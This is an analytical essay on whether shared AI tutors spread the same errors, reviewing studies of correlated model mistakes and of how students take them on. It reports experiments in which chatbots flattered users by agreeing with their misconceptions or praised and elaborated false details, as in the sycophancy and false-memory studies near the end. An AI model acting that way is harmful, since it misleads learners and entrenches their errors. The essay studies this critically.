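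Supervision also complicates the price argument. In the Eedi trial, running LearnLM cost about a third of a penny per chat. Including the supervising tutor's time raised the estimated cost to 86p, 14% less than the £1.00 for a tutor working alone. The estimate is rough because it comes from a simulation in which tutors played the pupils. Tutoring would be nearly free only if nobody checked the messages, and the trial didn't test unchecked tutoring. Schools Week reports that it is unclear how involved human teachers will be in the government's scheme.

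Even at its strongest, the argument that cheap tutors help poor pupils supports AI tutors in general and shared ones only indirectly. Five cheap tutors on five base models would serve those pupils as well as one would. The number of base models is likely to be small because training one costs so much that few companies can afford it, and each of them must spread the cost over many users. But that doesn't require a country to choose just one.

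### The risk of settling on a method too early

Hedden and Raghavan reject most objections to monoculture, but they concede that a single system may stop exploring. They call this perhaps the most compelling objection, and it applies to teaching more easily than most of the hiring theory does.

Suppose a tutor can explain division by a fraction in two ways. Pupils can draw how many quarters fit into three wholes, which works for 60% of them, or rewrite both numbers with a common denominator, which works for 50%. The tutor tries each method on ten pupils, and by bad luck the drawing works for only four while the common denominator works for five. If the tutor then always uses the method with the better record, it drops the drawing and gathers no more evidence about it. The drawing's record stays at 40% while the other method's remains around 50%, so the tutor may never go back to the drawing,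 and no one learns that it was the better explanation.

Hedden and Raghavan model this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player learns how well an option pays only by choosing it. For given starting evidence, write w for the probability that one such tutor settles permanently on the worse method. If k tutors learn separately from the same starting evidence, the probability that all of them do so is

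$$w^k$$

With w = 0.3, one shared tutor gets stuck on the worse method 30% of the time, while the chance that four separate tutors all get stuck is below 1%. If even one of them settles on the better method, the combined records will eventually show which method is better. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a monoculture is more likely to leave society ignorant of the better option.

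In hiring, competition for the same candidates reduces the problem, because some firms have to try people lower on their lists. But schools can all use the same explanation, so competition doesn't force any of them to try a second one. Hedden and Raghavan say the theorem gives a strong reason to prefer polyculture when everyone is free to pick the same option. There is also little evidence about AI teaching to start from. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52 causal studies, up from 20 in March, but still describes the evidence as sparse.

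However, the theorem covers only what an observer who sees all the records could work out. Under polyculture, some tutors may go on using the worse method for years unless someone compares results across schools and the others take notice. Human teaching has plenty of variety but a poor record of comparing results and learning from them.

A shared tutor could also deliberately test different ways of teaching. Large online platforms already experiment on their users, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, and having more users lets them detect smaller effects. A standard trial needs roughly 38,000 pupils per explanation to detect a difference of one percentage point between two explanations that each work for about 60% of pupils. No school has that many pupils, but a national tutor could enrol them in days. Smaller products run trials too. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026)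 describes an independent, rapid randomized evaluation that compared Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, with pupils' usual revision. The same method could compare two explanations within one product.

A shared tutor can test explanations better than a thousand separate classrooms can, if its provider wants to find out what teaches best. Providers have a commercial reason to experiment, but they can measure clicks and return visits sooner than what a pupil still knows a month later. A provider that experiments to keep users may end up with strong statistical support for an explanation that teaches less well.

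### Who looks for a tutor's mistakes

A single system is also easier to inspect. Hedden and Raghavan argue that if every firm uses one ranking, an investigator can trace discriminatory results to it, whereas with many rankings the results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. A university could put 10,000 chemistry questions to one AI tutor in an afternoon, but nobody could do that with every chemistry teacher in England.

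Complaints about a shared tutor also add up faster. Suppose one in 10,000 pupils who hear a false explanation reports it. A tutor that gives the explanation to a million pupils will get about 100 reports. A teacher who gives it to 150 new pupils a year would wait 67 years, on average, for the first report. When the provider corrects the error, every later pupil gets the better explanation, while a school may keep using a textbook with an error until it buys a new edition.

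The weak point is the assumed reporting rate of one in 10,000. A pupil can report an explanation as false only after coming across a different one from a teacher, a book or a friend with another tutor. As the shared tutor replaces those sources, the rate falls, and it falls most for errors that the other sources repeat. Correcting an error is also harder than it sounds, because a developer has to add an instruction or train the base model further, then check that other answers haven't got worse.

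In the Eedi trial, tutors did have a duty to find mistakes. They took responsibility for every message, and afterwards they reviewed the ones they had edited or rewritten. They found no harmful content and five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. One gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and another contained a stray word of Chinese. A teacher writing in Eedi's newsletter admitted to a considerably higher error rate in the classroom. But the review left out messages that tutors approved unchanged, so it would have missed any false statement they hadn't noticed.

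No one has that job in ordinary use. The pupil doesn't know enough, the teacher doesn't see the conversation, and a ministry that has staked its reputation on a national tutor doesn't much want to publicize the tutor's failures. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, since a firm profits when it spots a good candidate whom its rivals' algorithm overlooks. A rival tutoring company gains less from explaining lift correctly, because parents and schools can rarely tell. Academics have a better incentive, since an error in a tutor that millions use makes a more interesting paper than one in an obscure app. Outside scrutiny therefore probably grows with concentration.

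An AI provider that finds an error may also not announce it. A teacher who discovers on Sunday that last week's lesson was wrong can tell the class on Monday. A provider that keeps its conversation logs could send a correction to each pupil who received the false explanation, which no textbook publisher could ever do. But while American carmakers have to notify owners when they find a safety defect, AI companies face no comparable rule for incorrect lessons, and it is cheaper for them to fix the model quietly.

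## Whether different models make the same mistakes

When a provider corrects an error without announcing it, a pupil who has already learned the error can still discover the mistake by asking another tutor, unless that tutor makes it too. The protection this offers depends on how often tutors are wrong and how often they make the same mistakes.

### How often tutors are wrong in 2026

The best models now make few mistakes on standard problems in well-documented subjects. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 200 introductory engineering problems about trusses, the triangular frameworks that support bridges and roofs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.0%, and six of the thirteen models solved more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Luna, also from OpenAI, came last with 64.5%, so a student can infer little about a model's error rate from its provider. *BLUEX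 v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on open-ended questions from the entrance exams of two leading Brazilian universities. Scores ranged from 4.18 to 9.10 out of 10, and mathematics and questions with images were the hardest.

Many of the remaining errors concern material that is scarce in the training text. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the sounds, spelling and grammar that young children need to learn to read. The best models scored above 90% in both English and Kiswahili. But the best model priced at ten cents or less per million tokens scored 96.4% in English and 69.6% in Kiswahili, and the best one small enough to run on a phone scored 91.7% and 51.9%. Every question was in English, even those about Kiswahili, so a tutor that has to converse in Kiswahili may do worse.

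Models also struggle with national and recent material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models 1,042 questions without giving them web access. Some of the hardest questions depended on a recent court ruling or the text of a particular Colombian resolution. For written answers, no model scored above 0.45 on a 0-to-1 scale of agreement with an expert's answer. A tutor with a search tool or the right course material should do better on such questions.

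AI models have improved less clearly at giving feedback on students' work than at solving problems. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) found errors in about 7% of the 2,389 comments GPT-4 made on a statistics mock exam in Munich in January 2024, although the model had the correct solutions. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 on a computer graphics exam in Saudi Arabia. The model's comments were accurate on 92.8% of the answers that had lost marks and 97.8% of those with full marks. The error rate was about the same, but the task was harder because the answers were handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English. The model had the most trouble with drawings.

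A comment can also be true without addressing the student's misunderstanding. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that university instructors flag a conceptual error in 15.0% of their comments, while language models do so in 4.8% to 7.4%. For the weakest answers, the figures are 31.5% for instructors and 5% to 7% for models. The models mostly list what is missing from the answer, which would not help the boy who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), four commercial models detected a student's mistake at least 91.5% of the time but located it only 72.5% to 78% of the time, as judged by an automatic grader.

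Some errors depend on what the student says. Apostolakis and colleagues gave each model a correct solution along with a message from a student who insisted that it was wrong. On problems each model had already solved, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6% of cases and the open-weight model GLM-5.3-Flash in 50.0%. Because the models differ so much, switching tutors would help many students with this kind of error, though the same may not apply to factual errors.

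### What 350 models got wrong together

The largest study of shared errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). For each pair of models, it takes the questions that both got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer. This error agreement rate leaves out the questions that both models answered correctly, where two good models are bound to agree.

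The answers came from two public leaderboards, Stanford University's Helm and one run by the software platform Hugging Face. Both use multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that chose wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so they would agree by chance much less often.

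| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Error agreement expected by chance | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Error agreement observed | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 97.5% | 100% |

In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two, but such close agreement suggests they may be the same model under two names, and a school that bought both would have had little way to know.

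Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to its error agreement when the others stay the same. On Helm, having the same developer adds only 2 percentage points, while having two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 13. On Hugging Face, a shared developer adds about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same increase in accuracy about 5. A school that switches providers therefore gets somewhat different mistakes, but it loses some or all of that benefit if both models are very accurate.

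The same pattern appeared when twenty models rated how well 60 applicants fitted 30 jobs from their résumés. The models' departures from human ratings were correlated. In a simulation, twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the difference isn't all error, but it shows that separate choices can add little when the models' ratings are correlated. Most of the models in the study are now two or three years old. The finding about accuracy suggests that their successors agree more, though nobody has repeated the study with current tutors on school questions.

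### Tempting wrong answers

As with the false account of lift, models from competing companies can pick up the same mistake from the same text. Mercury is the closest planet to Earth on average, because Venus spends long periods on the far side of the Sun. Most people answer Venus, because its orbit comes nearest to ours. If web pages and old quiz books mostly give Venus as the answer, every model trained on them is more likely to give it too. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a similar pattern in 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems. Models from four families differed from the expected answers in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts.

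One tempting option is enough to produce the agreement on Helm without any contact between the models. If a share q of all wrong answers to a question goes to each wrong option, two independent models that both err will agree with probability

$$E=q_1^2+q_2^2+q_3^2$$

If wrong answers are split equally among the three wrong options, E is 0.33. If one option gets 75% of them and the other two get 15% and 10%, E is 0.595, almost exactly the Helm average. Exam writers deliberately include wrong options that attract many pupils, usually by working out what a pupil with a common misconception would answer.

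This also helps explain why accurate models agree more. A weak model makes many random mistakes, and two models rarely make the same one. As models improve, the random mistakes disappear but those on questions with a tempting wrong answer remain, so a larger share of their errors coincide. Faulty answer keys have the same effect. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question where the official answer is B but all four tested models answer D. If D is right, the best models will appear to share an error because they share the correct answer.

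Incomplete questions can also produce what look like shared errors. *FinExam-10K* (2026) identified 188 finance exam questions that all seventeen tested models missed, but 141 of them lacked context needed to answer them. On the median question, 81% of the models chose the most popular wrong option, compared with about 60% by chance. On 41 questions, all seventeen chose the same wrong option. With two wrong options, as most of these questions have, that would happen by chance about once in 65,000 questions. Pupils often leave out context too, for example by photographing question 4b without the table above it, so tutors may make the same wrong guess about what was missing.

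### How hard questions create agreement

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question whether such figures show a monoculture. Garg also worked on the paper by Kim and colleagues. Any claim that models agree too much depends on a null model, which is an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models choose among the wrong options at random. Jo and colleagues argue that the null model should also allow for some questions being harder than others.

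Suppose two tutors answer the same 1,000 questions, 800 easy and 200 hard. Each tutor gets 2.5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. Within each group, the two tutors' errors are independent.

| | Questions | Wrong answers per tutor | Both tutors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 32.5 |
| Total expected if difficulty is ignored | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

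If two unrelated tutors each get 10% of 1,000 questions wrong, an analyst who ignores differences in question difficulty would expect 10 shared errors. The actual number is more than three times as high.

To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues use item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives every model an ability θ and every question two numbers, d and a. A higher d makes the question easier, and a higher a means that the question separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

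$$P(\text{correct})=\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number into a probability. With θ = 1 and a = 1, the chance of a correct answer is 97.5% when d = 0.96 and 60% when d = −0.75, as in the table. If there are several kinds of ability, such as algebra and reading, each has its own θ and a, and the formula adds up the products. After fitting the formula to real answers, Jo and colleagues subtract the predicted probability from each result and check whether two models' remainders are still correlated. If they are, difficulty and ability don't explain all the agreement between the models.

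In their first experiment, they applied this to the same two leaderboards. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a tempting wrong option counted as an item that is hard to reject. The models looked strongly correlated until the formula included difficulty. Then most of the correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the formula but changed which models they fitted it to. They started with only OpenAI's models on Helm and found almost no excess correlation, although these models probably share much of their design and training. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other companies. They repeated this with 57 small programs that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty of these were random forests, which combine many decision trees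 and all work in much the same way. The forests looked correlated only when the analysis also included other kinds of program.

This happens because the formula estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so shared errors are hardest to detect when every model makes them. If five tutors all give the false account of lift, the formula rates the question as very hard and predicts that all five will fail, so their agreement does not look unusual. Adding a pilot's correct answer lowers the estimated difficulty, and the five matching failures then exceed what the formula predicts.

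Jo and colleagues also fitted a version of their statistical model with two kinds of ability. On Hugging Face, the AI models fell into two groups that corresponded more closely to their developers than to their strengths, and the researchers conclude that some monoculture exists there. On Helm, the AI models differed along little more than a single scale of accuracy. This could mean either that they are independent and vary in quality or that they are too similar for the analysis to detect what they share. The researchers also prove that a null model with enough hidden factors can explain away any pattern of agreement, so no formula alone can settle the question.

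If two tutors give the same wrong answer, a pupil who wants a second opinion gets no warning, whether the tutors agree because the question was hard or because the companies used the same web pages. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy. Teachers and textbooks can correct mistakes that only language models make, but they help much less with questions that people find equally hard. On those questions, a shared tutor may be no worse than what it replaced.

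### Fifteen models on Colombian law and 67 on mathematics

Recent studies come closer to measuring what a student would gain by asking several tutors. On the 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm, because Manrique and colleagues don't give a chance rate. If the 87% is the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, even random choices would produce a high figure. Two failing models that picked at random would average 67%, and a single failing model would count as 100%.

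Manrique and colleagues also took a majority vote of all fifteen models. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. They conclude that voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But the models averaged only 74.6%, and the vote beat eleven of them, so a student who chose a model at random would usually have done better by using the vote. The vote would have been right about 98% of the time if the models had erred independently, so their shared errors eliminated most of the potential benefit.

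The paper also reports that models clustered by strength rather than by company. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence of shared errors because the measure also counts correct answers, and most of the agreement between two strong models comes from questions they both answer correctly.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The best single model was wrong on 16.4%, and on nearly a third of those problems every other model was also wrong.

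Comparing models two at a time cannot show how often they all fail on the same question. Suppose three tutors are each wrong on 10 questions in 100, and every pair is wrong together on 2. If all three pairs share the same 2 questions, no tutor gets those right. If each pair shares a different 2, at least one tutor is right on every question. Chen's statistical model used the pairwise correlations on the mathematics problems to predict that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

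Errors were also correlated almost as strongly between models from different providers as between models from the same one. On a mixture of easier tests, the average correlation was 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Still, a group of different models that were about equally good beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average.

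The format of the questions mattered more. When 52 models answered 130 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions, and every model failed on 10 of them, or 12.7%. Options hide joint failure because at least one model will usually guess right. Even if all 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that they would all miss a given question is less than one in a million. Pupils seldom ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the 12.7% figure is probably closer to ordinary use. But Chen counted only whether the models were wrong, not whether they gave the same wrong answer. The difference matters because a pupil who gets different wrong explanations from two tutors can at least see that something needs checking.

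### Claude and Gemini

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the choice of provider can matter a great deal. In the study, 47 people put 62 open questions to ten chatbots. Without knowing which chatbot had written each answer, they rated how closely it matched one written by experts. Claude and Gemini came closest, and they strayed from the expert answers on different questions, with a correlation of only 0.12 between them. Among the other eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, the correlation averaged 0.90, or 0.84 after allowing for the difficulty of each question.

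With 62 questions and a measured correlation of 0.12, the true correlation could be from about −0.1 to 0.4, but it is clearly not 0.9. However, the ratings don't measure errors, because a correct answer could get a low rating for differing from the expert's. On average, the raters placed the other eight chatbots between "completely unfaithful" and "mostly unfaithful," even in mathematics, where the same generation of models does well on tests with checked answers. Gemini also did very well on reasoning and badly on professional knowledge, while Claude's ratings were more even. That difference alone would lower the correlation between them.

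The two companies' models look much more alike in Spiro's forecasting test, where the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. The low figure from Aledhari and colleagues is therefore a reason to test this pair on schoolwork, but it isn't enough for a school to rely on when choosing a second tutor.

### A test with school questions

A direct test would use questions that pupils ask, in their own words and languages, without multiple-choice options. It would cover several countries' curricula and include pupils' work for the tutors to correct, as well as questions written after the models' training ended. Teachers would check every answer key first. They would also have to grade the answers, at least the disputed ones, because a model that grades other models may share their errors.

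If researchers kept some multiple-choice questions, they would need to rotate the answer options. Ali (2026) found in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters, though one small model caused most of it.

The main result should be how often a second tutor fails to expose an error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure. It takes every question on which at least one of two models is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer:

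$$P(\text{same wrong answer}\mid\text{at least one wrong})=J\times E$$

J is the chance that both tutors are wrong when at least one is, and E is the error agreement rate. For the two tutors in the table of easy and hard questions, J is 0.19, because both are wrong on 32.5 of the 167.5 questions that at least one gets wrong. If E is 0.60, as on Helm, they give the same wrong answer on 12% of those questions (0.19 × 0.60), and a pupil who compared their answers would see a disagreement on the other 88%. A second tutor's usefulness depends as much on J as on E, so it can still be useful when the error agreement rate is 0.60.

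The test also needs comparisons that don't come from other language models. Otherwise, shared blind spots would pass as hard questions, the problem Jo and colleagues describe. Qualified teachers should answer a sample of the same questions from memory, which would show what people find hard and how often two teachers make the same mistake. Researchers should also ask each tutor every question several times in fresh conversations, since a tutor sometimes answers correctly on a second try. They could then compare each error by the first tutor with answers from the same tutor, a tutor from another provider, or a teacher.

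If the second provider repeats an error as often as the first tutor does when asked again, choosing among providers hardly protects pupils. If it repeats errors no more often than a teacher would, the case against a few shared tutors is much weaker for factual questions. A result in between would show how far a second provider can replace a teacher as a check on errors. The result could easily differ between arithmetic, where mistakes are often slips, and history, where tutors may repeat the same popular account.

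A test of this size is feasible. If each tutor gets 5% of questions wrong, 4,000 questions would yield about 200 errors per tutor, enough to measure a 30% repeat rate to within about six percentage points. The teachers' time would cost more than running the models. Apostolakis and colleagues spent roughly $2,000 to run thirteen models on their engineering problems.

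## Whether students take over a tutor's mistakes

A mistake that every tutor makes does little harm if pupils don't believe it or have forgotten it by the following week. Transmission is the passing of a tutor's error into what a student believes after the session, and for the belief to last, several things have to happen. The pupil has to receive the error (exposure) and believe it (acceptance). No teacher, book or classmate corrects it afterwards, and the pupil still remembers it when the subject comes up again. For any one error, the share of pupils left with a lasting false belief is

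$$t=e\times a\times(1-c)\times r$$

Here e is the share of pupils who receive the error, and a is the share of those pupils who believe it. Someone later corrects a share c of the believers, and a share r of the uncorrected believers still remember the error at the end. Most of the research concerns a.

The average error rate is a poor guide to how many students will see the same mistake, because errors can cluster. In the Munich statistics exam, about 7% of GPT-4's comments contained an error. Herklotz and colleagues found one to five faulty comments on each of nineteen tasks, but more than 30 on each of two others. One systematic mistake appeared in 34 comments, and in another 30, GPT-4 got the scale of a regression variable wrong. A course that sent out such comments unchecked would give dozens of students the same wrong explanation.

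### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, measured whether learners accepted a chatbot's errors. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot freely, along with an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting a problem, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

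Learners who encountered a chatbot's errors had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a release from Tiffany Li's university. They got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for learners whose chatbot made no errors. Using the middle of each range, the errors reduced the number of correct answers by about 56%.

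Many participants checked a reply only if it clashed with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Participants who trusted it less caught more errors, while people with little chatbot experience and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Accuracy fell most among women and among people who knew little statistics beforehand. These differences are less certain than the overall effect because they come from small groups within a sample of 177 people, and because the study was quasi-experimental, without the safeguards of a fully randomized trial.

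Because the researchers planted the errors, the 15% is evidence of how readily learners accept a mistake, not of how often real tutors make one. Some participants may have doubted a reply without pressing the button. On the other hand, few pupils doing homework have a textbook open beside the chatbot and a reward for finding its errors. Participants also did the practice problems in the same session, so the results don't show whether anyone still believed the error a week later.

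Students' own accounts fit these results. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), they say they catch obvious errors in familiar subjects but tend to miss subtle errors of reasoning in unfamiliar ones. Noticing a mistake may not make them much warier. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes an AI tutor that accepted a computing student's backwards explanation of some code. The student discovered the mistake from the model answers and blamed AI's poor memory. Participants in that study usually explained such mistakes away, whether they thought the tutor was human or AI.

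Knowledge of the subject helps students avoid taking over a tutor's mistakes. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), Yi, Xie and colleagues gave 158 university students access to GPT-4o while they learned game theory. They classified 24 students as mainly correcting the model's errors, 7 as mainly verifying its answers and 47 as mainly copying them. The rest tried problems themselves first or didn't use the model. Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to work actively and critically. In a parallel Python course, the model made almost no mistakes, so students got little practice in catching them, and none fell into the error-correcting group.

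Students who copied the model's answers did little better on a later exam without AI than students who never had access to the model. Someone who copies an answer without thinking about it may not absorb its error either, so the students most likely to retain a mistake could be those who read the explanation and try to understand it.

### Hedged answers and warnings

In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to the chatbot's style. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, fewer people adopted its wrong answers, but the effects on how much they learned were mixed. One would expect this if a tutor hedges true and false statements alike, because the hedging makes pupils more cautious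 about everything without showing them which answers to check.

A general warning has the same weakness. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief studied 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practised systems of linear equations with hints from a cartoon fox named Maddox. One group read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance. The other read only that they should pay careful attention to it.

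Pupils warned about the fox's mistakes asked it for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 in the other group. The two groups did not differ significantly in error rate or time taken. The warned pupils may have wanted to check one hint against another, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves.

Maddox, a rule-based tutor, made no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether a warning helps pupils reject a false explanation. Many pupils also missed the final test because the school cancelled classes, and the paper reports no learning results.

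### When the tutor agrees with the student's mistake

The planted errors in the statistics lesson came from the chatbot, but a tutor can also leave a student's own error uncorrected. Training on user ratings encourages this kind of agreement. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 undergraduates repair two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on the same base model, but one was instructed to go along with the student's beliefs. The other had no such instruction and usually corrected misconceptions.

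Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one, a result statistically indistinguishable from zero. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on them about equally often, but spent much more time following bad advice with the flattering chatbot.

Before and after each task, students rated twelve statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The corrective chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the flattering one barely changed them. Neither changed beliefs that were already right. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was mainly on students' confidence.

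Seventeen of the 24 students did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable. Five of the seventeen sensed a difference but attributed it to features such as tone or formatting. Some blamed their own questions for the poor results. Students who often used chatbots in daily life were harmed less by the flattery, although a sample of 24 is too small to settle that.

A tutor that flatters pupils by agreeing with them leaves each with their own mistakes, so it doesn't necessarily make a class more alike. But many pupils already share the same misconceptions. If eight pupils in a class always subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, a flattering tutor can leave all eight doing so, and a test would show the same pattern as if the tutor had taught them the error.

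### Wrong explanations that still helped

Two experiments suggest otherwise. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, by Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 252 learners solved maths problems with feedback that was always right, wrong half the time or always wrong, or with no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who got none, but they were also more confused and took longer. The researchers suggest that these learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result.

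However, learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time showed no significant gain, and real tutors are wrong far less often than that. The final test also repeated the questions from the first one, so it provides little evidence about whether learners could apply what they had learned elsewhere.

Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Math Education with Large Language Models*, tested people on new but similar problems without assistance. Those who had seen explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers did worse than those who had seen correct explanations, but better than those who had seen only the correct answer. A slip in the last line of a worked solution can leave intact the method that the next problem requires. Li and her colleagues planted errors in the facts that learners were supposed to acquire. The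 false account of lift is an error of that kind, because it contains no sound method for the pupil to keep.

### What happens in the following week

Few students seem to go back and check what they learned. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students took an unannounced test about a week after a study session. Only 5% said they had looked up anything more about the topic, and none had studied it. But school pupils return to a topic in lessons and revision, so a teacher has more chances to correct them than this figure suggests.

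Checking with another AI tutor can help or hurt. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that strong agreement among several AI advisers led people to rely on them too much, while a single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to conform. Long use may also weaken people's own judgment. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot corrected participants' false beliefs during conversations, but over four weeks the participants became worse at judging new items without it.

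The best evidence on memory comes from a simulated police interview in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). Two hundred people watched a silent video of a robbery. Some then answered a chatbot's questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was about a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had come on foot. When a participant said yes, the chatbot praised the answer and elaborated on the false detail.

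Witnesses interviewed by the chatbot gave false answers on 36.4% of the five details, compared with 10.8% for people who had no interview. A week later, the interviewed witnesses' rate was 36.8%, so their false memories had not faded. But the rate for people without an interview had risen to 20.4%, which narrowed the chatbot's effect from 26 percentage points to 16. A false memory of a robbery also differs from a false belief about statistics, which a pupil may use, test or hear contradicted during the week.

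How many pupils keep a tutor's error matters more for a class than for any one pupil. In the earlier example, five classmates who share a tutor that is wrong on 2% of facts answer by majority vote. Suppose now that each classmate independently has some chance of keeping an error and otherwise gives the right answer.

| Chance that a pupil keeps the error | Wrong beliefs per pupil, per 1,000 facts | Majority wrong |
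|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 2% |
| 56% | 11 | 1.2% |
| 28% | 6 | 0.3% |

The 56% figure comes from the loss of correct answers in the statistics lesson. If half of those pupils forgot the error or had it corrected, the figure would fall to 28%. That would halve each pupil's false beliefs and cut the majority's errors by more than three quarters. The gain is smaller in schools that group pupils by ability, because grouping puts the pupils who know least and are easiest to mislead together.

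### Forecasts before and after ChatGPT

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* looks for errors passing from models to people outside the laboratory. Its first part used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and found the error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models. For comparison, Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. The second part tests whether the models' errors then reached the human forecasts.

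Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the last crowd forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. The crowd did move towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But events were unfolding in the meantime, and both people and models tend towards the truth. Spiro therefore separated the two influences:

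$$\Delta=\beta_0+\beta_1(o-p)+\beta_2(m-p)$$

Here p is the crowd's earlier forecast, Δ is its later change, m is the models' forecast, and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. β₁ measures the crowd's movement towards the truth, and β₂ measures any further movement towards the models' forecast. The estimate for β₂ is 0.023, so when the models' forecast was 10 percentage points above the crowd's, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards it (95% interval −0.3 to 0.7). Spiro concludes that no transmission from the models to the crowd is detectable.

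The study was too small to rule out an effect, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size it estimated. Timing is a bigger problem, because forecasters in February 2023 could have consulted the first version of ChatGPT, but Spiro took the models' forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in 2024 or later. The test works only if the early chatbot's forecasts were skewed in the same direction as those of the later models, and if enough forecasters had begun to follow it within about two months of its release.

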